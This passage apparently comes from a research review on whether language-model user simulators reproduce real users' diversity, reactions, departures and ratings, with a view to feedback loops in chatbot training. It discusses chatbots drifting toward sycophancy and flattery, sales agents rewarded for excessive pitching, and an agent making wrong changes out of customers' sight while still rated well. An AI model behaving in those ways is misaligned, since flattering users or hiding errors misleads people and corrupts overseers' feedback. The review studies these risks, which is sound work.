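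Mehri and colleagues also compared the simulators with one another and found a JS below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons, so many simulators are much closer to each other than to real people. A researcher who repeats an experiment with a second model as the user may be testing almost the same population twice. Mixing simulators that behave differently improved the match to real people. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced JS on coding to 0.226, and mixing Gemini with UserLM-8b reduced it on writing to 0.401. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model that it resembled made the match worse.

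The clusters for coding show that users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions, asked for alternatives and pointed out errors about as often as real users. However, they were seldom terse or commanding, and they greeted, praised and thanked the assistant too often. If an update made a chatbot long-winded, this simulation would include few of the impatient users most likely to object.

Some of the measured gap has other causes. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a newer Qwen model, and people write differently to different assistants. The baseline doesn't include this difference, because both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT. The simulators also received only a summary of each user's goal, without the person's background. WildChat probably over-represents software developers, and the study used only its English conversations. The size of the gap is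 therefore uncertain, but these causes are unlikely to explain all of the ninefold difference on coding.

A simulation can have a small JS divergence from real users and still leave out an important group. If it matched real users perfectly except for omitting a behaviour found in 2% of conversations, the JS divergence would be about 0.007, a quarter of the difference between the two groups of real coding users. A researcher worried about a susceptible minority therefore has to look for that minority specifically.

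### Evidence from simulated surveys

Surveys, unlike anonymous chat logs, can show whether a simulator captures how individuals differ, because a person and their simulated twin can answer the same questions.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers and asked it to respond to new studies as that person would. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20.

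The twins also stayed close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.252 from its human counterpart's, but by only 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person. This can be hard to see from accuracy scores alone. The twins scored 0.748 out of 1, while the model scored 0.734 without any personal information and random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where predictions often had a low average error because they were close to what is typical of people in general.

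*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) isolates what is particular to each person's answers by subtracting the average answer to each question, then uses repeated surveys to separate stable differences between people from noise. People's own answers from about four weeks earlier recovered 58% of the stable part, while a language model with a rich persona recovered about 10%.

Simulated people also vary less than real ones within social groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. The researchers collected 100 free-text answers to each question from each group and each model. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. When the researchers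 sorted the answers into five categories, the GPT models' answers tended to fall into only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, while some human participants explained that non-binary people differ in which pronouns they use.

Realistic variety also depends on how traits combine. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the earlier answers of members of LISS, a long-running Dutch survey panel. The personas improved the match to the overall distribution of answers to individual questions, but did not reproduce how each person's answers were related. Simulated users may therefore misrepresent the relationship between visible traits and ratings. The chatbots in the manipulation experiments relied on that relationship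 to choose their targets.

### What two-hour interviews add

The strongest evidence that simulated people can be varied comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, and most answered again two weeks later, so their two sets of answers could be compared. The researchers built several simulations of each person and tested them on questions withheld from the model.

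| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5%, two weeks later |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The fuller simulations regained more than half of the lost spread, and their opinions were less uniformly linked. They agreed more often with the person they simulated (73%) than with a simulation given no personal information (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. A smaller model did even better after training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. The same training with demographics alone helped much less, so a large part of the gain came from the interviews and surveys.

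The two studies differ in how closely the information about each person related to the questions being predicted. Peng and colleagues used mostly personality tests, cognitive tests and economic questions to predict reactions to new situations. Park and colleagues used life stories and opinions to predict other opinions and facts about a person's life. They removed questions that overlapped directly, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

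Interviews did not help simulations predict what people would do in economic games played for real money, where participants decided whether to share, trust or cooperate. No prompted simulation predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice. These games are closer than opinion questions to what a feedback loop requires, because responding to a chatbot is also a behaviour. Twins built from interviews may therefore match the range of people's opinions without matching the range of their behaviour towards a chatbot. PRISM-X is more directly relevant, because its people and twins took part in the same chatbot experiment.

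Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 in total. Researchers can reuse the interviews in many simulations, but collecting them costs far more than writing one-paragraph personas, which seem to offer a cheap substitute for human participants.

### Why the variety disappears

One likely cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant, because the model keeps its assistant style when it plays a user. Naous and colleagues found that their simulators predicted real users' messages better when they started from a model without this training. They also measured how little the wording of different opening messages overlapped. Real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, and GPT-4o, prompted to play users, scored 74.4%. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen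 model was closer to real users before assistant training than after it.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem starts before fine-tuning, when models learn to favour likely text, which pushes out less common views. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model best meets the standard training objective by giving each continuation, including rare ones, the probability it has in the data. They also found little variety in the answers of a model whose fine-tuning data left out moralising replies, but that model was still fine-tuned, so the result doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of earlier training. Making GPT-4's word choices more random didn't solve the problem, because it began to produce nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

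Thin personas remove variety in a way that simple statistics can explain. Let Y be a person's answer on a numerical scale and X the information in the persona. The variance of the answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The variance in a population's answers comes partly from differences between the average answers of people with different personas, and partly from differences among people who share a persona. If a model always gives its best estimate for a persona, all simulated users with that persona give the same answer, and the variance within personas disappears. If personas account for a quarter of the total variance, the simulated answers would then have only half the real standard deviation, even if every estimate were correct.

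Accuracy and variety can therefore conflict. With demographic personas in Park and colleagues' study, the older GPT-4o produced 94% of the real spread and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 70%, but GPT-4o matched fewer of the participants' answers (56.2% against 60.4%). Some of GPT-4o's variety was probably error. A richer persona can reduce the conflict by moving variation from the second part of the equation to the first, if the model uses the extra detail. Models often don't, as Peng and colleagues found with twins built from answers to 500 questions each.

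Safety training may also keep models from playing some kinds of people, such as users who are abusive, bigoted or determined to hurt themselves, though the evidence is indirect. Peng and colleagues found that people's answers correlated less with their twins' answers on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to lean toward the acceptable answer. Training models to avoid certain topics could cause this, but so could a lack of candid answers in the data.

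Models can write at least some of these people when asked, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for the 2024 manipulation study. A researcher can add a missing group to a simulation in the same way, but must know that the group exists and use data from real people to decide its size.

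## Whether simulated users react to a changed model as people do

Each round of retraining works like an experiment on users. The developer replaces model Mₜ with Mₜ₊₁, and the next update depends on how differently users respond to the two. A simulated population with the right mix of people can still get this difference wrong, so a forecast of drift needs an effect match, meaning that the switch changes simulated users' responses in the same way as real users' responses.

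### Realistic answers with wrong effects

Adjusting a simulator's prompt until its responses resemble recorded human ones can make it worse at predicting how people's responses will change. Li and Ji tested this approach in their study of climate messages. They chose between prompts using 5,093 participants who had seen no message, so they could not check how well each prompt predicted the messages' effects. The prompt that added the answers of six similar people gave the most accurate individual answers with all three language models. But when Li and Ji used it to predict what the messages changed, the errors grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome.

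The largest errors were in predicting behaviour. In one task, participants could have up to eight trees planted. Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting the messages' effect on this task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Another prompt, which made the model first reason about the person's values and sense of obligation, reduced the errors about effects in eight of the nine combinations. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers would not reliably have led to this one.

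Giving feedback is also a behaviour, so the reason for these errors matters when a model is trained on feedback from simulated users. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers it was 0.39 with a plain prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model seems to predict what people do from what they think. A simulator with this fault might predict that everyone who dislikes a reply will complain or leave, when many people just carry on.

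Common tests of simulators can miss such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether three published sets of tests gave the damaged versions lower scores. Each set caught five or six of the ten faults, and none caught a simulated user who excused one assistant's mistakes but not another's. Simulated users told to approve broken work got higher combined scores than the undamaged ones, although feedback from such users would not train an assistant to fix its mistakes.

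Companies routinely show two versions of a page to randomly chosen customers, so they already have data to check directly whether simulated users react to a change as people do. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 such tests of marketing material from a large online shop. In each test, 1,000 simulated twins of real customers saw both versions. The average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, mostly because the twins reacted too strongly.

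The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the tests, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would do better. Most of the real effects were so small that repeating a test with real customers would give the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator also tended to predict success, which raised its score without helping it tell good versions from bad ones.

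Simulated effects can also be too small. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used headline tests from the website Upworthy and found that the raw simulated effect was only 39% of the human one. Researchers therefore can't correct every simulation by the same factor. Both teams greatly reduced the error by calibrating the simulation on human data. But every retrained model in a feedback loop is a new intervention, and Persson and colleagues point out that only human data can confirm that a calibration still holds for a new intervention.

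### When the chatbot disagrees

Drift towards sycophancy depends on what users do when a chatbot contradicts them. Huang studied this using 855 chatbot replies from WildChat that challenged a position the user had stated and 922 that endorsed one. A simulator read each conversation up to and including the reply, then wrote the user's next message or chose not to answer. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled each real or simulated message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot had written, or insisted on their own position.

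Huang's measure, the stance gap, compares two differences:

stance gap = [P(pushback | challenge) − P(pushback | endorsement)] for simulated users − the same difference for real users

A constant error in the rate of pushback cancels out. A gap below zero means simulated users react less to the chatbot's stance than people do.

| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap, in points |
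|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

The last column doesn't follow exactly from the first row because Huang ran the Claude simulators on only 200 conversations and compared each simulator with the real users in the same conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as people did, but it changed its behaviour in response to the chatbot's stance about as much as they did. GPT-6 Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to people's, but it didn't react to the chatbot's stance at all. A researcher who chose between the two by how closely their overall rate of pushback matched people's would have picked GPT-6 Luna, the wrong one for a training loop.

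Luna reacted instead to whether the chatbot was right, which Huang had a language model judge. Luna pushed back after 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements when the chatbot's position was correct, and after 49% and 58% when it was incorrect. Real users' pushback rose by only about five percentage points when the chatbot was wrong.

This could reverse the direction of drift. In conversations where the user was mistaken, real users pushed back 19% of the time when the chatbot corrected them and 12% when it endorsed the mistake. Luna pushed back 21% and 58% of the time, respectively. If a developer counts pushback as negative feedback, endorsing the mistake gets seven points less negative feedback than correcting it from real users, but 37 points more from Luna. Training on Luna could therefore make a chatbot less sycophantic when users are mistaken, whereas training on people would make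 it more so.

The seven-point difference comes from separate groups of conversations, and it depends on the model's judgments of who was right. Claude Opus 5.5 rejudged 150 of the challenges, and by its judgments real users also reacted to correctness, pushing back after 14% of correct challenges and 27% of incorrect ones. Luna's reaction was still about twice as strong.

According to Huang, this happens because the simulator behaves like an expert checking facts rather than a person with an opinion. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of 20 such conversations, and no real user did.

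Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna three real users' messages from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but Luna still didn't react to the chatbot's stance. Instructing Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, restored a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements. However, this instruction named the cue that Huang was measuring, so Luna may simply have followed it. Luna also still disputed 52% of the challenges it should have disputed only if it knew they were wrong, almost the same share as before.

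The size of Luna's stance gap is uncertain. After a challenge, 21% of its messages were claims that the chatbot had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), compared with 6% of real users' messages. In a sample of these claims, about half were insistence in other words. Counting that share as pushback shrinks the gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of the claims as pushback removes it. Language models made all the labels, and those from one alternative judge, on 100 conversations, showed almost no gap. The chatbot's stance was also not randomly assigned, so the users it challenged may have differed from those it endorsed.

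### When the assistant gets worse

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did use random assignment. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot that was either helpful or deliberately bad. The bad version misread keywords, focused on minor details and searched the catalogue with incomplete information. Participants who used it reported more frustration (0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38).

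The researchers compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second was also shown three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on human conversations. In the main test, the human data came only from people who had used the good chatbot. When the simulators were then tested with the bad one, the two with human data showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. These changes were closer to people's than the prompted simulator's were.

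This suggests that data about one version of a system can help predict reactions to a different one, which is encouraging for simulating feedback loops. It seems to conflict with Huang's finding that human examples don't help, but Huang gave the simulators single messages, while Meshi and colleagues supplied whole conversations, which show how a person's mood and requests develop. The bad chatbot in Meshi and colleagues' study was also easy to recognize as bad. A sycophantic update is a harder test because many users may like it.

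The match was only partial. A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations identified nearly all of them, whichever simulator had produced them. A language model estimated the simulated users' frustration, but it exaggerated the difference between the good and bad chatbots when checked on the human conversations. The participants were paid to complete a shopping task and risked none of their own money, so the study provides little evidence about customers who lose interest.

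### Customers who don't buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen sampled 374 conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a language model given the parent's profile and the real conversation so far wrote the parent's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale of interest: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4).

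For each pair of messages, let e be the simulated stage minus the real one. Chen averages e within each conversation and then calculates an outcome-conditioned contrast:

Δ = mean of e for customers who did not buy − mean of e for customers who bought

A constant error cancels here too, and a positive Δ means that the simulator overstates interest more for people who eventually didn't buy.

The average error was 0.40 of a stage for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers, so the difference (Δ) was 0.30 after rounding. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while the share showing consideration was 21.9% in real messages and 40.1% in simulated ones. The share about to buy was 4.3% in both. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. A DeepSeek model playing the parents gave similar results. Δ was much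 larger near the end of conversations (0.71) than early on (0.05).

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The average error almost disappeared, going from 0.24 to −0.04, but Δ barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Non-buyers were now only 0.10 of a stage too interested, and buyers were 0.19 too resistant. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other, because the model still didn't distinguish those who should lose interest from those who shouldn't.

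But even a perfect simulator would have a positive Δ. Two customers might have identical conversations until one writes "busy" and never buys, while the other asks about the price and buys. Given only the shared conversation, a perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time, so its average stage would be 1.5 for both customers. That is 1.5 too high for the non-buyer and 1.5 too low for the buyer, so Δ is 3.

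The simulator that was allowed to lose interest shows the same pattern of errors. Buyers made up about half of Chen's sample but only 28% of all conversations. With buyers weighted at 28%, the simulator's average error is about 0.02 of a stage. Allowing it to lose interest may therefore have worked better than Chen concludes, but Δ alone isn't enough to tell.

Chen's evidence on sales tactics avoids this problem because it doesn't sort customers by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. When the agent pressed for a decision, 19% of real customers' messages were resistant, compared with 11% of simulated ones. The simulator therefore fails on effect match, and training on such customers would reward pitching too much. These figures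 come from a simulator that wasn't told it could lose interest, so they don't show whether that instruction also corrects its reaction to a pitch. No person checked the labels, and customers in this setting may refuse unusually indirectly.

A researcher could lower Δ by telling the simulator how each real conversation ended. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would ruin the simulator for testing a new system. In its example, 80% of users buy one product when they see it, and 20% buy the other when they see that one. The old recommender showed each product half the time, so half of all users bought something. A simulator trained with the label "buyer" or "non-buyer" learns that half of users are buyers. If a new recommender shows only the better-selling product, real sales rise to 80%, but simulated sales stay at 50%.

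A label describing a user may partly reflect how the old system behaved. For example, a user may be labeled "easily frustrated" because an unhelpful chatbot frustrated them. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing users only by traits they had before the conversation, such as impatience, and updating their mood each turn based on what has happened so far.

### What a loop learns if nobody leaves

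Dissatisfied people can stop using a real service. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of thumbs down on a Meta chatbot user's first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and some of those users might have left anyway. Still, a simulation where everybody stays leaves out a common response to bad service, even if its ratings aren't inflated.

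If simulated users never leave, harmful tactics can look profitable. Suppose a second sales pitch persuades five customers in 100 but drives away 20, ten of whom would have bought later. In reality, the pitch loses five sales. In a simulation where the 20 stay and the ten still buy, it gains five, so training teaches the model to repeat it.

Departures also change whose feedback the developer receives. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service that new users join in every period while some existing users leave. The population settles when arrivals of each type balance departures. If a people of one type join each month and a share c of that type leaves, their number N settles where cN = a, so:

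N = a / c

Imagine a chatbot that has begun to flatter its users. Each month it gains 100 people who enjoy flattery and 100 who dislike it. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave each month, the groups level off at 1,000 and about 333 people. Three quarters of the users then enjoy flattery, although nobody has changed their mind. Training on their ratings would encourage more flattery, which could drive out more of the people who dislike it. A simulation in which nobody leaves would miss this effect because the two groups would stay equal in size.

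A simulation in which users never leave will probably overstate harmful drift if the developer treats a lost user as negative feedback, because the simulation lacks that penalty. It will probably understate the drift if the developer trains only on ratings from the users who remain.

Letting simulated users leave at a realistic rate solves this only if they also leave for realistic reasons. In Huang's study, Luna had the option not to reply and used it slightly more often after endorsements, whereas real users left slightly more often after challenges.

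### When the simulated person changes too

Simulated users can also appear to react to a new model because the language model has started to play somebody else. The hypothetical 30-year-old man with two health coaches, from Lin and colleagues, shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose that the persona gives only his age and sex, that half of such men are serious athletes, and that satisfaction out of ten depends on the man and the coach as follows (the numbers are invented):

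| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious athlete | 6 | 5 |
| Less active man | 8 | 7 |

Both kinds of man prefer the technical coach by one point. In a randomised experiment, each coach gets the same mix of men, so the averages are 7 and 6. But the language model infers the missing details from the conversation. If it plays an athlete in 90% of conversations with the technical coach and in 10% of those with the general coach, the averages are:

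- technical coach: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2
- general coach: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8

The general coach now seems better by 0.6 points, although every individual prefers the other one.

In symbols, let L be what the persona states, x the traits it leaves open, a the version of the system, and Y the outcome. A randomised experiment and a simulation average over different populations:

- experiment: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] P(x | L)
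- simulation: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] P(x | a, L)

The only difference is the a in the last term. It lets the mix of unstated traits depend on the version, as it does in ordinary data when different kinds of people choose different products. Lin and colleagues call the resulting error selection bias:

observed effect = true effect + selection bias

The selection bias is the change in the outcome when the mix of people changes and the coach stays the same. Moving from the 10% mix of athletes to the 90% mix lowers average satisfaction from 7.8 to 6.2 with the technical coach and from 6.8 to 5.2 with the general coach. The bias is −1.6 in both cases, so the observed effect is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6.

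Nobody can read the unstated traits directly, but a researcher can test for a shift with a negative control. This is a question whose answer the system could not have changed, such as whether the man ran a marathon before he met the coach. The researcher asks it after each version of the conversation and measures how far the answers differ:

total variation distance = ½ Σ_z | P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L) |

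Here z runs over the possible answers. If all the athletes in the example have run a marathon and none of the other men have, 90% answer yes with one coach and 10% with the other, so the distance is 0.8. In a large randomised experiment, the distance would be close to zero. A small sample gives a distance above zero by chance, and a question unrelated to the hidden traits can miss a real shift.

Lin and colleagues ran this test on six models in three settings. In one, simulated people read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then gave their opinion. In the other two, they discussed a book or a film with an assistant told to praise or criticise it. Afterwards, the researchers asked them about fixed traits such as race, citizenship and political party. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence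 another.

Most of the models gave clearly different answers depending on which statement or assistant they had encountered. For example, whether a film was praised or criticized could change the simulated user's race or party. The two smallest and oldest models shifted very little in the film conversations, but they were also the worst at remembering their personas. Lin and colleagues suspect that capable models shift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from context. If so, better models alone won't remove the problem.

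Their remedy is to fill in the persona until the two populations match. After both versions of the conversation, the researcher asks about a missing trait, such as how often the man trains, then picks one answer at random from all the runs and writes it into the persona for both versions. If the answer is "twice a day", the model is more likely to play an athlete with both coaches, and the comparison becomes 6 against 5, the correct one-point advantage. The researcher repeats the procedure until the negative controls differ little between the two versions.

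Adding detail to the personas often helped. In the opinion survey, the distance between the two populations fell as the personas became more detailed, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. With some models, however, adding ordinary demographic details such as income, education and marital status initially made the shift worse. Questions closely related to the topic were more reliable. In the conversations, GPT-OSS-20B improved little. Lin and colleagues did not compare the adjusted effects with effects on real people, so a stable estimate could still be wrong.

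Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already described the problem in simulated shopping. If a researcher raises a price, the model may assume that something else about the shopping situation has changed. They warn that each detail added to a prompt becomes unnaturally prominent in the simulated decision, and they prefer to tell the model how the experiment works instead. This improved the results for every model they tested on their benchmark of 40 products.

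Telling the model about the experiment is harder to justify in a feedback loop. A simulated shopper who knows that the price was set at random can still make an ordinary purchase, but a simulated chatbot user who knows that developers are comparing two versions has information that real users usually lack, and may write or rate differently because of it. Adding details to the persona instead avoids this problem. A simulated twin already has many of these details, but only a comparison with the real person, such as the turn-by-turn comparison in PRISM-X, can show whether they are enough.

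Simulated users are harder to check over repeated training than in a single comparison, because some of their traits should change between rounds. A customer's tastes may well shift after weeks of recommendations, as RecLoop allows, but age, upbringing and purchases made before the first round cannot. A researcher can ask the simulated users about these fixed facts after every update, in copies of the conversation that never enter the training data, to check whether Mₜ₊₁ is still interacting with the same users as Mₜ.

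## Whether simulated ratings resemble real ratings

A simulated user can write what a person would write and still rate the conversation differently. The simulation can be wrong about whether users give a rating, what score they choose, and what that score depends on, such as whether the answer was correct or flattering. Most simulations make every user give a rating, whereas hardly anyone does on real services.

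### Who gives feedback

People also rarely rate the AI tools they use at work, though they do so more often than users of Meta's chatbot, who put hearts on 0.1% of replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding chatbot inside Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the patient records system of an academic medical centre, where staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%).

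The users who give ratings aren't representative of all users. Residents (doctors in training) used the medical assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) found in a 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users that daily users were more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

Whether someone gives feedback also depends on how the conversation went. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports praise in only 1.25% of users' messages, since satisfied users often just end the conversation. Let p be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user rates, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The share of ratings that are positive is then:

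q = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, the ratings are a fair sample, however few there are. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction. If quality means the share of satisfied users, dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

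Other services get mostly positive ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79.8% of 563,612 pieces of feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive. Ratings alone don't show what share of conversations satisfied the user. That share would be about 80% if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, but 66% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate.

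Williams and colleagues kept only the highest and lowest simulated ratings, which makes feedback sparse but doesn't account for which users would have rated. A more realistic simulator would first determine whether each user leaves a rating, using response rates measured on the service being simulated, and then produce a score.

### How simulated scores compare with people's

Zhou and colleagues collected human and simulated scores for the same conversations. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop by looking up and changing records. A language model normally plays the customer, but here 451 people in the United States did, in three conversations with GPT-5.2 for each of 165 tasks. Afterwards, participants answered questions about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, how smooth the conversation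 felt and whether they would use the agent again.

GPT-5.1 then answered the same questions about the people's conversations. These conversations were with real customers, so unrealistic customer messages can't explain its errors. The question about human-likeness had three possible answers (no, partially and yes), and GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 steps above people's, which is 55% of the distance from "no" to "yes". On five-point scales, GPT-5.1 also overstated the overall score by about 0.7 points (18% of the scale) and willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Other models generally showed similar patterns.

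These errors would cancel out in a comparison of two agents if GPT-5.1 overrated both equally. The study can't show whether it does, because people talked to only one agent. Inflated scores also leave less room at the top of the scale to reward an improvement.

To compare 31 simulators, the researchers combined six measures into the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

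- **D1, communication style:** features such as message length and politeness.
- **D2, information:** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **D3, clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions.
- **D4, reactions:** frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- **ECE, expected calibration error:** how far the agent's success with simulated customers differs from its success with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
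- **MAE, mean absolute error:** the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's, as a fraction of the scale.

Each of the four D scores is the average of several comparison scores. If M is the simulator's figure for some feature and H is the human figure, the comparison's score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score is 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 48.

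| Simulator | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Task outcomes | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 61.8 |
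| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM, trained on Reddit opinions | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

Ratings make up only a sixth of the index, so a high USI is weak evidence that a simulator's ratings are realistic. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, came closest of all 31 simulators to people's ratings but wrote some of the least realistic messages. A researcher who needs simulated feedback is better off using the ratings column than the overall index, and could use one model to write the user's messages and another to rate.

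The human figure of 97.4 for ratings is surprisingly high. On a five-point question, two people who differ by one point differ by 25% of the scale, so an average difference of 2.6% would mean they nearly always gave the same answer. The figure may instead compare group averages, in which individual disagreements cancel. If so, the simulators' ratings are closer to the best achievable match than they appear in the table.

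More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Within OpenAI's GPT series, the index rose with general capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3 Haiku. The ranking also depends on the task. In the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users on coding.

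Some differences that lower the index hardly matter for a feedback loop. For example, D1 counts dashes, which appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages and 1.7% of people's. But D4 doesn't measure whether frustration follows the agent's mistakes, even though that matters a great deal. It counts signs of frustration anywhere in the conversation, so GPT-5.1's score of 88.1 doesn't show that it reacts to mistakes as people do.

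The researchers also tried to improve the simulated customer by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but the model expressed doubt about twice as often as people did and used emotional language less often than before. Its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Task success as feedback

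Instead of using ratings, a developer can reward the agent for completing the task. τ-bench bases this reward on an automatic check of whether the shop's or airline's records end up as they should. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the check's results often differed from people's judgments. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The researchers attribute this to the check being too rigid, and τ-bench has known faults. Another possible cause is that customers can't see every record the agent changes, so an agent that makes a wrong change out of their sight would get good ratings but no reward from the check.

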